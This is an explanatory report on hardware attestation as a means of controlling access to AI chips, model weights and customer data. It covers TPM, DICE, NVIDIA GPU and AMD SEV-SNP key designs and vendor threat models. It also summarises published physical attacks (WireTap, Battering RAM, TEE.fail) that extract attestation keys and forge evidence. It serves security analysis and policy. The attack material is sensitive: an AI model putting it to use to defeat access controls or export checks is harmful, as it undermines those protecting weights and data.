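# Hardware attestation for controlling access to AI computing

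## What hardware attestation is and what access it is asked to control

Hardware attestation lets a computer show a remote party which machine it is and what firmware and software it started with. One of the computer's chips signs a statement of these facts with a key held inside the chip, and the remote party checks the signature before deciding how to treat the machine. In AI, the decision is usually whether to allow access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), a customer's data, or the chips themselves.

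Suppose a server with eight GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, asks a laboratory for the key to an encrypted model. The exchange goes like this:

1. A verifier, the service that will check the server, sends it a nonce: a random number for one-time use.
2. The server already holds a list of measurements. As it started, it ran each piece of firmware and software through a hash function, which reduces a file of any size to a short string. Changing one bit of the file gives a different string, and nobody should be able to construct a second file that gives the same one.
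3. A chip in the server signs the nonce and the measurements together, with a private key that stays inside the chip. The signed bundle is the evidence.
4. The verifier checks the signature with the matching public key. A certificate chain ties that key to a genuine chip: the maker has signed a certificate for the chip's key, and further certificates vouch for the maker's signing key, up to a root that the verifier has on file.
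5. The verifier confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares each measurement with a reference value, the hash of an approved version.
6. The laboratory's key service, here the relying party, reads the result and sends the key or withholds it.

In symbols, the evidence consists of a nonce *n*, measurements *m₁* to *mₖ*, and a signature σ = Sign(*sk*; *n*, *m₁*, …, *mₖ*), where *sk* is the chip's private key. The verifier accepts if σ is valid under the certified public key, *n* is the number it just sent, and every *mᵢ* is on the approved list for component *i*.

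The nonce stops a server from replaying evidence that it recorded before someone changed its firmware, but only if the verifier picks the number. The chipmaker NVIDIA documents a command for its GB200 rack switches in which the nonce is optional. If the caller leaves it out, the switch's management controller generates one, and an auditor who later receives the evidence cannot tell when the chip signed it.

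Passing attestation also establishes something fairly narrow, because a measurement shows "identity, not behavior" (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, *AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). A chip will sign the hash of a backdoored system image just as it will sign the hash of a clean one, so someone has to know which hashes belong to trustworthy software. The result then has to lead to action, and the Trusted Computing Group warns in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a verifier does nothing for security if its results go into a log that nobody reads.

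### The roles in RFC 9334

The usual vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, an informational document published in January 2023 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. The attester is the machine that produces evidence, the verifier judges that evidence, and the relying party acts on the judgement. The verifier and the relying party are separate roles, and each applies its own policy, which has its own author. A relying party may therefore refuse a server even after the verifier finds that it runs approved firmware, for example because the model in question is too sensitive for that site.

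The verifier also relies on two other roles. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the attester measures and signs properly, often through a certificate for its key. A reference value provider publishes the measurements to expect from approved versions. One organisation can fill several roles. In *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, NVIDIA names itself as both endorser and reference value provider for its networking products. It also runs a verification service for its GPUs. A laboratory that uses NVIDIA for every role gets the chip, the certificate, the approved hashes and the verification results from one company. Birkholz and colleagues do allow a relying party that wants more assurance to require the verifier to attest to its own state first.

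The messages can travel by two routes. In the "passport model", the server sends evidence to the verifier, gets a result back, and presents that result to any number of relying parties. In the "background-check model", the server sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it unread to the verifier and waits for the result. The passport model saves work in a large cluster, where the same server may have to satisfy a job scheduler, a storage system and a key service, but the result describes the server as it was when the verifier checked it.

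### Which chip signs

On many servers, one of the signers is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores measurements and signs reports about them. Birkholz and colleagues note that a TPM relies on another component to supply those measurements. In the switch trays that NVIDIA documents, the start-up firmware takes the measurements and adds them to the TPM's registers, and the TPM answers a verifier's query with a signed copy. What a verifier can learn from the signed copy therefore depends on the firmware that took the measurements.

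Other signers belong to a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that isolates code and data from the machine's own operator. Cloud companies rent out virtual machines, several of which may share one server under a supervising program, the hypervisor. The hypervisor can ordinarily read everything inside them. A confidential virtual machine runs entirely inside a TEE. Asad and colleagues describe AMD's version, SEV-SNP, in which a separate processor on the CPU die generates an encryption key for each virtual machine. The hypervisor never holds this key. The same processor measures the machine's initial contents and signs the evidence. The customer still has to trust AMD, the cryptographic algorithms and the software inside the virtual machine, and has to trust the host company not to attack the hardware physically.

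### What an AI node contains

A node is a server that is admitted or refused as a unit, although it contains multiple computers. NVIDIA's DGX B300 server has eight GPUs and draws 14.5 kilowatts. The running example is a cluster of 1,250 of these servers, which has 10,000 GPUs and draws about 18 megawatts.

| Part | Job | Per server | In the cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPU | AI computing | 8 | 10,000 |
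| CPU | Runs the operating system and feeds the GPUs | 2 | 2,500 |
| NVSwitch chip | Connects the GPUs inside the server | 2 | 2,500 |
| ConnectX-8 network card | Connects the GPUs to other servers | 8 | 10,000 |
| BlueField-3 data processing unit | Carries storage and management traffic | 2 | 2,500 |
| Baseboard management controller | Lets staff run the server remotely | 1 | 1,250 |

Most of these parts run firmware that a measurement of the CPU's software does not cover. The management controller, for example, gives remote staff a keyboard, a screen and storage on the server, even when too few power supplies work for the server to boot. Anyone who took it over could reach the machine underneath its operating system. NVIDIA therefore gives separate signing keys to the chips in the GB200 switch tray that guard the management controller, the CPU's start-up firmware, the switch chip and a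 programmable logic chip, while a TPM covers the bootloader. NVIDIA's network cards from the ConnectX-7 onward can also attest.

GPUs also need their own evidence because data leaves the CPU to reach them. If a confidential virtual machine passes a customer's records to an unchecked GPU, it can't ensure that they stay protected there. Intel offers a composite check that gathers separate evidence from the virtual machine and the GPU. Some layers have no component that signs evidence. In NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, filled in for an eight-GPU Dell server, a validation report from the manufacturer or integrator backs the entry for the server model and motherboard.

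Birkholz and colleagues call such a machine a composite device. One part, the lead attester, collects evidence from the others, adds its own statement of how the parts fit together, and sends everything to the verifier. The statement is needed because valid signatures from eight genuine GPUs do not by themselves show that the GPUs are in the same server.

Checking more parts also produces more false alarms. If all 23 parts in the table signed separately, one round of checks on the cluster would produce 28,750 pieces of evidence. If one in a thousand failed because of a software glitch, the round would raise about 29 false alarms, spread over about 28 servers. The Trusted Computing Group worries about this because large AI clusters have almost no spare capacity, and a single bad signal can lead to hardware worth millions being rejected. After a month of false alarms, an operator will be tempted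 to accept hardware that fails the checks.

### From the TPM to attested GPUs

The TPM dates from 1999, when a group of technology companies formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance. AMD, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded its successor, the Trusted Computing Group, in 2003, the year the first TPMs reached users. The Group's *How the TPM will protect computing devices over the next 25 years* (2025) puts the number of devices that now contain one at over two billion. Critics objected early on that a chip that guards secrets from its owner can also serve whoever wants to restrict the owner. The free-software activist Richard Stallman called it "treacherous computing", and the cryptographer Ross Anderson warned that control of the infrastructure would bring enormous power. Some critics proposed an "owner override", which would let an owner physically at the machine make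 it attest to whatever the owner chose. The Group's members refused, and defenders of the design argued that a statement the owner can forge is worthless to everyone else. The defenders were right about the mechanism, and controlling access to AI hardware relies on the property the critics disliked, that owners cannot choose what their machines attest to.

Cloud computing then created a need to protect data from the owners of the machines processing it. Intel's SGX isolated individual programs, but *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) attributes SGX's poor uptake to difficult development, limited compatibility and slow performance. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect whole virtual machines, so existing software runs unchanged. For GPUs, NVIDIA's engineers started from a feature that kept decrypted Hollywood films inside a closed region of graphics memory, and asked whether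 something similar could protect computation. This led to the H100, the first GPU with confidential computing. According to NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI / Cybersecurity*, confidential computing on the H100 entered early access in July 2023 and became generally available with version 12.4 of the company's CUDA software. In January 2026 NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, which VentureBeat describes as the first platform to extend the protection across a whole rack, with 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them.

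### Three access decisions

A laboratory or cloud provider may want to release model weights and jobs only to nodes it knows. In one use case from Birkholz and colleagues, a service holding a model checks the device that will run it, then sends the model, or the key to an encrypted copy already on the device. Schambach and colleagues built EnclaveX to check the program too, because an administrator of Kubernetes, the software that places jobs on servers, can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and act as its most privileged user. EnclaveX checks the virtual machine and its GPUs, then the hash of the running application, before releasing decryption keys to that application.

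A laboratory that runs the 1,250 servers on its own premises can choose to accept only its own machines. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a verifier can store the keys of particular devices and trust only those, instead of every device the manufacturer has certified, because possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible. A genuine GPU server in someone else's warehouse would then fail attestation. For large numbers of machines, they recommend that the owner run its own endorser, which is easier to maintain than a list of keys.

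A customer deciding where to send data is in a weaker position, because the machine belongs to the party the customer wants to check. The Trusted Computing Group proposes that cloud operators show customers that an approved vendor made the device, that its serial number matches the machine promised, and that it runs the intended software version. The software check is the difficult one, because a customer sees a hash and usually has no idea what the software behind it does. The Group concedes that an unexplained hash means little if a state has compelled the provider to install a compromised build. It proposes either a shared audit that many customers can rely on or publication of the deployed software with a tamper-resistant log. The log does not ensure that anyone reads the code, but it prevents an operator from installing a malicious version and later hiding that it did so.

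The problem is hardest for a government deciding who may operate exported chips. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025, enough chips for 45 clusters the size of the running example. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a new Commerce Department rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. Knowing who bought the chips in a third-party data centre does not tell the government who is using them.

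Congress may also require technical checks. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips within a year of enactment, and in mid-November 2026 negotiators were working on it as part of the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that periodic on-site audits would count as such a mechanism in the committee version of March 2026. Ping-based location verification, which bounds a chip's distance from known servers by timing its signed replies, would also count. The department would choose the mechanism, so it could comply without requiring attestation.

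These decisions differ in how much error they can tolerate. A DGX B300 has 2.3 terabytes of GPU memory, enough for about 2.3 trillion weights at one byte each, so a single wrongly admitted server could hold a complete copy of a very large model. One wrong decision in 1,250 may therefore amount to failure if the goal is to keep weights secret, while for a government that wants to limit total computing power, the same mistake lets through 0.08% of the cluster.

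These cases also differ in what happens when a check fails. A laboratory can withhold the decryption key, which prevents the server from running its model, and a customer who is not satisfied with the evidence can withhold their data. An exported GPU, as sold today, works without a government's permission. For a failed check to matter there, the government has to attach a consequence to it, such as a lost licence or a stopped shipment, or require chips that stop working when permission expires.

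## Deciding which attackers the check must withstand

When a government controls exported chips, the party it wants to check may own the chips and can take the servers apart, a problem that a laboratory usually avoids. No form of attestation can withstand every attacker, so chipmakers publish a threat model for each security feature, which lists the attacks the feature should stop and the attacks that others must handle. Attestation suits an access decision only if the first list covers the attacks that the likely attacker would use.

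### Five attackers

In rough order of power, the attackers are:

1. A remote intruder, who breaks in over the network through a software flaw or with a stolen password.
2. Another tenant, who rents a virtual machine on the same server and tries to reach the neighbours.
3. An operator who controls the host software and can replace the start-up firmware, the hypervisor and the drivers. A rogue administrator has this power, and so does a remote intruder who gets far enough.
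4. A physical attacker, who has the machine in hand and can attach equipment to it.
5. The manufacturer, or a state that can compel it. The manufacturer designs the chip, signs its firmware and certifies its keys.

The ranking isn't strict. A technician with physical access but no password can do less in some respects than a remote administrator. TEE.fail, the most far-reaching of the physical attacks that researchers published in 2025, requires the attacker to have physical access and also compromise the kernel, the core of the operating system (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). A server's owner already controls both the hardware and the kernel.

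### What the chipmakers promise

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all focus on the operator who controls the host software. For SEV-SNP, *Strengthening VM Isolation with Integrity Protection and More* (AMD, 2020) assumes that everything on the server except AMD's chip and the protected virtual machine is malicious and possibly working together: the start-up firmware, the hypervisor, the drivers, the other virtual machines and any device plugged into the board. AMD's two earlier versions assumed a hypervisor that was "benign but vulnerable". Intel (2026) likewise promises that software attackers cannot read protected memory, alter it, or replay it by restoring an old copy.

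NVIDIA extends these CPU features to the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker that NVIDIA's design must withstand. This attacker may install different firmware on the GPU, move it from one virtual machine to another, tamper with its traffic to the CPU, or pull it out of the server.

A design that resists a hostile operator should also resist another tenant or a remote intruder who takes over the hypervisor. It does not protect a customer whose own application is vulnerable. The virtual machine is trusted, so an intruder who enters through the application is inside the protected area, and the evidence still contains the hash of the approved, vulnerable software.

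The promises do not cover every software attack. Some attacks use side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long an operation takes. In slides from 2021, AMD's Singh listed several kinds that SEV-SNP does not stop. Researchers later showed that a malicious hypervisor could spy on virtual machines through features that divide up cache and memory bandwidth. AMD replied in *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* that these techniques were out of scope, and advised programmers to write code whose timing does not depend on secrets.

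Denial of service is another gap, because a hypervisor can always refuse to run a virtual machine and an operator can always cut the power. For a laboratory guarding weights, this causes delays but leaks nothing. It matters more to a government that wants to switch off a chip remotely, because an operator who can disconnect the chip can also block the order. A remote limit therefore has to rely on permission that expires unless renewed, so that an operator who disconnects the chip eventually loses permission to use it.

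The promises about physical attacks depend on where the attacker attaches the equipment. This table draws on the Intel and AMD documents, the account by Gu and colleagues, and NVIDIA's own white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

| Attack | Intel and AMD CPUs | NVIDIA GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile hypervisor reads or alters protected memory | Resist | Resist |
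| Host cuts the power or refuses to run the job | Exclude | Exclude |
| Attacker examines main memory after shutdown | Resist | Rely on the CPU |
| Attacker taps the link between CPU and GPU | Leave to the GPU and the link | Resist |
| Attacker taps or alters main memory traffic while the server runs | Exclude, though some Intel CPUs resist some tampering | Aim to resist, but rely on the CPU |
| Attacker opens the chip package | Exclude | Exclude |

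The fifth row contains a contradiction. In NVIDIA's August 2025 paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur set the goal that an interposer, a device inserted into a connection to observe or change the data passing through, must not leak data from either the CPU–GPU link or main memory. They also explain that the protection of the virtual machine's data in the server's main memory depends on the CPU maker. Intel and AMD had already excluded live attacks on that memory from their threat models. A customer who read only NVIDIA's paper would have expected more protection than the whole server could give.

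The GPU generation matters as well. When a confidential virtual machine uses all eight GPUs of a Hopper server, the GPUs exchange data unencrypted, and someone who taps the links between them could read it. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts this traffic.

None of the three companies claims to protect customers from itself, though they differ in how much power they keep. Intel keeps a copy of a root key from every processor and derives from it the key that the processor will use to certify its evidence, according to *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, by Intel engineers Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021). Anyone with Intel's records, whether a thief or a court, could in principle derive the same key. NVIDIA burns a private identity key into each H100 and destroys all other copies during manufacture, so the key can't later be stolen from NVIDIA's files, according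 to Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*. But NVIDIA still signs all the firmware that the GPU runs and decides which keys count as genuine. A state that could compel NVIDIA could demand a certificate for a key that belongs to no GPU.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

In the autumn of 2025, two academic groups published three attacks on server memory. All three require physical access to the server and defeat protections that withstand software attacks.

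WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted the attestation key from a server with Intel's SGX. The equipment cost less than $1,000 second-hand, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and extracting the key took under 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, needed a device that cost less than €50 and worked on both Intel and AMD servers. On Intel servers, it let the attacker read and write SGX-protected memory at will. The attack leaves no trace, and KU Leuven says physical access could come through data-centre maintenance staff or government surveillance programmes. Intel and AMD issued software fixes in response to the same team's 2024 attack, BadRAM, but software cannot easily fix the weakness behind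 Battering RAM because it is in the hardware.

Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. TEE.fail, which the WireTap group published in late October, works on DDR5, which current machines use. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. In their own summary, *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues again put the equipment at under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier published work, and describe the attacker as a hobbyist with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

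The attackers extracted the key that certifies attestation keys from fully patched Intel machines, which Intel's attestation had given its best status, "UpToDate". Anyone with this key has the equivalent of *sk* in the first section's notation. They can use a computer with no protection to sign any nonce the verifier sends, along with any measurements they choose, and the forged evidence will pass every check.

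On AMD's newest server processors, the team instead recovered the signing keys of a program running inside a confidential virtual machine, even though these processors have an added feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor. This breaks the virtual machine's secrecy, but it is less serious than stealing a key used to attest the processor.

The team passed the check while running AI workloads with no protection. They did not need to break the GPU either, because they presented genuine NVIDIA evidence from another computer and backed it with forged CPU evidence.

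They then tested live services. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain's infrastructure, handled millions of dollars a month and relied on Intel's TDX to prevent its operators from cheating. A malicious operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of users without being detected. Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million, kept one master key in the protected memory of every validating machine. The researchers read a private key from one machine's protected memory and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network. This attack did not use a stolen attestation key, so even perfect revocation of such keys would not have prevented it.

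A laboratory's model is exposed in much the same way as Secret's master key. If all 1,250 servers in the running example decrypt the same weights, an attacker can steal them by compromising just the least protected server.

### Faster encryption for more memory

The weakness came from a deliberate choice. Intel's original SGX kept counters for protected memory in a tree, with the top level inside the chip. If someone put back an old copy of a memory block, it no longer matched the counters and the check failed. The tree slowed memory access, because reading one protected block could require fetching several levels of the tree as well.

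Johnson and colleagues explain that this design scaled poorly because each additional level multiplied the protected memory by eight and required more reads. According to Chuang and colleagues, the limit rose from 512 megabytes under the old design to one terabyte under the new one, a factor of 2,048. The old tree would have needed four more levels to match that, since three would have multiplied the memory by only 512. Without more levels, Intel would have had to make the counter store on the chip 2,048 times as big. *SecScale* (2024) gives lower limits, 128 to 256 megabytes for the old design and 512 gigabytes for the new one, but the growth is at least as large. Cloud customers needed the space. Gu and colleagues, for example, gave each of their test virtual machines 64 gigabytes, which is 128 times Chuang's figure for the old limit.

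Intel dropped the tree and adopted AES-XTS, a fast standard cipher. It computes the encrypted block as

*C* = E(*K*, *a*, *P*),

where *K* is the key, *a* the address in memory and *P* the data. Nothing in this formula changes from one write to the next. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, which is what cryptographers mean by deterministic encryption. Someone who sees memory only once, such as a thief who removes the memory chips, learns very little. Someone who can watch the traffic for a while sees values recur, and can begin to match them to known data.

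NVIDIA's Nertney and Mandakolathur call repeated ciphertext "unacceptable" on the link between CPU and GPU, and NVIDIA mixes a changing number into each message so that identical messages produce different ciphertext. This adds little overhead on a link because messages arrive in order and each end can keep a running count. But a processor may return to any block of memory at any time, so every block needs its own counter. A terabyte contains about 17 billion 64-byte blocks, and an eight-byte counter for each would use an eighth of the memory, with more needed for the tree that protects the counters.

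The new design still kept software attackers out, with less overhead. The processor marks each block that belongs to SGX, and if ordinary software tries to read one, it gets a fixed value instead of the encrypted data. Johnson and colleagues openly showed what Intel had given up in a table comparing the two designs' protection against hardware attacks. The old design protected secrecy and integrity and prevented replay. The new one is marked "no" for integrity and replay, and "yes" for secrecy, with an asterisk limiting that protection to attackers who see the encrypted data only once. By 2026 Intel had changed the secrecy entry to "partial".

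Some newer Intel processors offer an optional mode that stores a short check value with each block, so most altered data fails the check. Intel (2025) recommends this mode against attacks like Battering RAM. The check values take space from the codes that correct memory errors, which makes the server somewhat less reliable. The mode also leaves the encryption deterministic and does not stop replay, so it does not protect against TEE.fail.

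Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the encryption engine of existing processors through microcode, the low-level code that a manufacturer can update after sale. The memory weakness will therefore remain in these processors for as long as people use them. Firmware flaws may be easier to exploit, since many need no physical access, but the vendor can usually patch them and refuse the old version.

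### Whether the operator can provide the missing protection

SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that Intel and AMD both consider all three attacks outside the threat model because they require physical access. Intel declined to assign the first two an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gave the same response to an earlier report from the KU Leuven researchers and others. In effect, the data centre's operator has to keep attackers away from the motherboards.

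Schneier objects that physical access is exactly what these features are supposed to guard against. This is a fair criticism of the marketing, since companies sell confidential computing as a way to avoid trusting the host. But Intel and AMD had both published the exclusion in their technical documents years earlier. AMD excluded tampering with live memory traffic partly on the grounds that such attacks are very complex and need significant resources, which is less convincing now that Battering RAM has done it with a €50 device.

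The vendors' answer mostly works for a laboratory with its own building. Because the laboratory is the operator, it can lock the racks, watch the technicians and separate the people who open servers from the people who control the kernel. An insider with both physical and kernel access remains a danger, since one server can hold the whole model.

Locked racks don't help, though, if the laboratory's verifier accepts every genuine Intel processor. An attacker can then buy a server of the same kind, extract its key at home and use it to request the weights. The verifier also has to accept only the keys of the laboratory's own machines, as the first section described, but this does little unless those machines are physically protected. Intel similarly suggests that owners can use their machines' certificates to show which ones they control. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain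 services have started to do this or to check that a machine is in a known cloud.

A customer who sends data to a large cloud company can usually make the same bargain. The company has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose, and confidential computing reduces the number of people who could read the data from everyone with an administrator's password to the few who can both open a server and control its kernel. This is a real gain, although the customer must still trust the host. The bargain fails when the host is anonymous, as with the blockchain services that let anyone join who could present good evidence. It also fails if the customer's adversary is the state where the data centre stands, because that state may be able to order the company to let it in.

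In export control, the vendors' answer that physical security is the operator's job can fail completely. If a smuggler or a front company owns the servers, the party responsible for preventing physical attacks has a motive to carry them out. The owner can work in private and for as long as it takes. At WireTap's 45 minutes per key, one set of equipment running day and night would extract a key from each of the 1,250 servers in the running example in 39 days, plus the time to open the machines. The owner may need fewer keys, since one stolen key can be used to sign for any number of servers until a verifier notices.

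A government could ask for evidence from the GPU but not the CPU. This avoids the weakness in main memory, because the GPU's memory is in the same package as its processor. An attacker would have to open the package, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and very likely to destroy the chip. That should deter someone who has one GPU, but an owner of 10,000 could ruin a hundred while learning how and still have 99% of the cluster. NVIDIA also excludes this attack, so the government would be relying on a protection that the manufacturer does not promise.

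A foreign data-centre company that wants to keep buying American chips has reason not to tamper with its servers, and the government may instead be worried about one of the company's tenants. The existing threat models fit that case much better than one in which the owner is the attacker, provided that the government has another reason to trust the owner, such as inspections or a check on where the chips are.

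| Attacker | Laboratory releasing weights | Customer sending data | Government controlling exported chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote intruder | Chips resist capture of the host; the laboratory must secure its own software | Chips resist capture of the host; the customer must secure its own software | May misuse a licensed cluster without its owner's knowledge |
| Another tenant | Absent from the laboratory's own servers; chips resist on rented ones, apart from side channels | Chips resist, apart from side channels | May be the banned user, who rents openly and has no need to break in |
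| Operator who controls host software | Chips resist, apart from side channels and denial of service | The main reason to use confidential computing; chips resist, with the same gaps | Chips resist tampering, but the operator can block messages |
| Physical attacker | Needs locked racks and a list of the laboratory's own keys | Acceptable risk at a trusted cloud; no protection at an unknown host | May be the owner; vendors exclude the case |
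| Manufacturer, or a state that can compel it | The laboratory has to trust it | The customer has to trust it, which is hardest if that state is the adversary | An ally if the government can compel the manufacturer; a threat if a rival can |

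## Giving each node an identity that is hard to copy

A laboratory that wants to accept only its own machines needs each machine to hold a secret that no other machine has. Each chip usually gets its secret at the factory. Either the factory's equipment generates a random number and stores it by blowing microscopic fuses in the chip, or the chip generates the number itself and outputs only a public key. With the first method, a computer outside the chip briefly holds the secret. The second method depends on the chip's random number generator, because two chips that generated the same number would have the same identity.

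The manufacturer then signs a certificate for the public key, so that outsiders can tell it belongs to a real chip. The chip has to use the secret for years without leaking it to the firmware it runs. TPMs, DICE devices, NVIDIA's GPUs and AMD's processors protect the secret in different ways, and an attacker who breaks the firmware does more damage on some than on others.

### The TPM's endorsement key

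Each TPM derives its device identity key, called the endorsement key, from its own secret seed. According to *Trusted Platform Module 2.0*, part of the manual for the open-source VPN program strongSwan, the derivation always gives the same result, so the TPM can recompute the key whenever it needs it. A certificate for the public half of the key follows the format in the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG EK Credential Profile for TPM Family 2.0*.

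The endorsement key doesn't sign evidence, and on most TPMs it can only decrypt. A separate attestation key does the signing, and the owner can have the TPM create as many of these as they like. The verifier therefore has to find out whether the attestation key and the endorsement key are in the same TPM. Otherwise an attacker could show a genuine TPM's certificate next to a signing key made on a laptop. A challenge settles the matter:

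1. The server sends the verifier the public halves of both keys, with the endorsement certificate.
2. The verifier picks a random secret *s*. It encrypts *s* and the attestation key's name with the public endorsement key. The name is a hash of the attestation key's public half and its properties, including whether the key can ever leave the TPM.
3. The TPM decrypts the message and looks for a key with that name. It releases *s* only if it holds one.
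4. The server returns *s*, and the verifier can now certify the attestation key, so that other verifiers don't have to repeat the challenge.

In symbols, the verifier sends Enc(*EK*; name(*AK*), *s*), where *EK* is the public endorsement key and *AK* is the attestation key. *TPM2_MakeCredential()* (2021) documents the command for this step. The command needs no secrets from the TPM, so the verifier can run it on an ordinary computer. A mailing-list post, *Device Identity Attestation with tpm2-tools*, shows the whole exchange in about a dozen commands.

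The challenge is reliable only while the endorsement key stays secret, because anyone who extracted that key could pass the challenge for a signing key held anywhere. It also identifies the TPM rather than the server, and on some servers the TPM sits on a plug-in board that a technician can move to another machine.

### Layered derivation with DICE

A separate security chip is impractical for many of the small controllers in a server. The Trusted Computing Group designed the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) to give such devices an identity with very little hardware. The device needs a secret stored in fuses, unchangeable start-up code, and a latch that hides the secret until the next reset.

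Call the fused secret *U* and the first two pieces of firmware *F₁* and *F₂*. In simplified form, the start-up code computes

*S₁* = H(*U*, H(*F₁*)),

closes the latch, and passes *S₁* to *F₁*. Then *F₁* computes

*S₂* = H(*S₁*, H(*F₂*)),

erases *S₁*, and passes *S₂* to *F₂*. Each stage derives a key pair from its own secret and signs a certificate for the key of the next stage.

Changing one byte of *F₁* changes *S₁* and every secret and key after it. The altered firmware can't sign with the old keys, even if it reports a false hash for itself. With a TPM, by contrast, if the firmware that takes the measurements reports false ones, they end up in validly signed evidence.

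An attacker who steals *S₂* through a bug in *F₂* can sign as that version of *F₂* for as long as verifiers accept it. When the vendor patches *F₂*, its hash changes and the device computes a new secret, which the attacker can't work out from the old one. A bug that exposes *S₁* is worse, because the attacker can then compute the secret for any version of *F₂*, approved or not, until the vendor patches *F₁*. If the bug is in the unchangeable start-up code, the attacker may get *U*, and no patch will help.

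Legitimate updates also change the keys, so something has to certify the new ones. A device can usually do this itself if the update affects only a later stage. The *Open Profile for DICE*, from the open-source embedded software project Pigweed, specifies details that the base standard leaves open, such as the size of the fused secret, how it gets into the chip, and how to derive and certify keys. So a buyer who knows only that a product uses DICE doesn't know who else had the secret when the factory installed it.

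### NVIDIA's device identity key

NVIDIA hasn't published the full design of its GPU attestation. Gu and colleagues reconstructed much of it for the H100 by intercepting messages, reading the open parts of the driver and comparing the results with patents. They conclude that only one security processor inside the GPU can read the device identity key fused into the chip.

The attestation key works somewhat like a DICE key. At start-up, the GPU mixes a fused secret with measurements of specific firmware to produce the attestation key pair, and the device identity key signs a certificate for the public half. The verifier receives a chain of five certificates:

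| Certificate | What it vouches for | Where the verifier gets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attestation | The key that signs this GPU's evidence | GPU |
| Device identity | This GPU, as a genuine NVIDIA device | GPU |
| Provisioner | The authority that certifies individual GPUs | Driver |
| Model | The provisioner's place under NVIDIA's root | Driver |
| Root | Itself, as the starting point of trust | Driver, then replaced by the verifier's own copy |

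The last replacement matters because a hostile operator controls what the driver supplies and could forge the whole certificate chain, including the root. The verifier also queries an NVIDIA server to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

A laboratory that keeps a list of its own GPUs should list their device identity keys, since the attestation key changes when the measured firmware does. The list also helps if someone steals the provisioner's signing key. The thief could invent any number of GPUs that pass every signature check, but none of them would be on the list. Someone who steals a listed GPU's identity key could still impersonate that GPU.

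### AMD's version-bound key

The first versions of AMD's SEV gave each processor one fixed key for signing reports, and the firmware version was just a field in the report. An attacker could install old firmware with a known bug, steal the key, and then sign reports that named the newest version. Patching the firmware didn't help because the key stayed the same.

For SEV-SNP, AMD replaced this with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which depends on both the chip and its firmware version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how it works on EPYC Milan, the server processor on which AMD introduced SEV-SNP. The chip has a fused root seed of 256 bits, and security version numbers run from 0 to 255. The root seed is the value for version 255, and each hash takes the chip down one version:

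*s₂₅₅* = root seed, *sᵥ₋₁* = H(*sᵥ*).

To reach version *v*, the chip hashes the root seed 255 − *v* times.

| Version | Hashes of the root seed | Can firmware at version 10 compute this version's secret? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 255 | 0 | No |
| 11 | 244 | No |
| 10 | 245 | Yes |
| 9 | 246 | Yes |
| 0 | 255 | Yes |

Firmware at version 10 can compute the values lower in the table by hashing again, but computing even the next value up would require reversing the hash, which nobody knows how to do. The chip actually gives the firmware two values: the secret for version 10, computed by hashing *s₁₀* once more with a fixed prefix, and *s₉*, from which the firmware can derive the secrets of older versions. The chip uses a similar chain for the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode, so the final key depends on all three version numbers.

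AMD deliberately lets each version derive the keys for older versions. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's certificate service needs time after an update to make the new certificates available, and the machine can keep signing with its old key in the meantime. An attacker who breaks version 10 gets the keys for versions 0 to 10, but a verifier can reject those keys by requiring version 11.

According to the IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service*, each certificate covers one physical CPU combined with one set of firmware. A verifier looks up the certificate by chip ID and version numbers, without involving the chip. AMD must therefore keep either each chip's seed or public keys computed in advance. If it keeps the seeds, AMD, like Intel, could sign as any of its customers' processors, and so could anyone who stole them.

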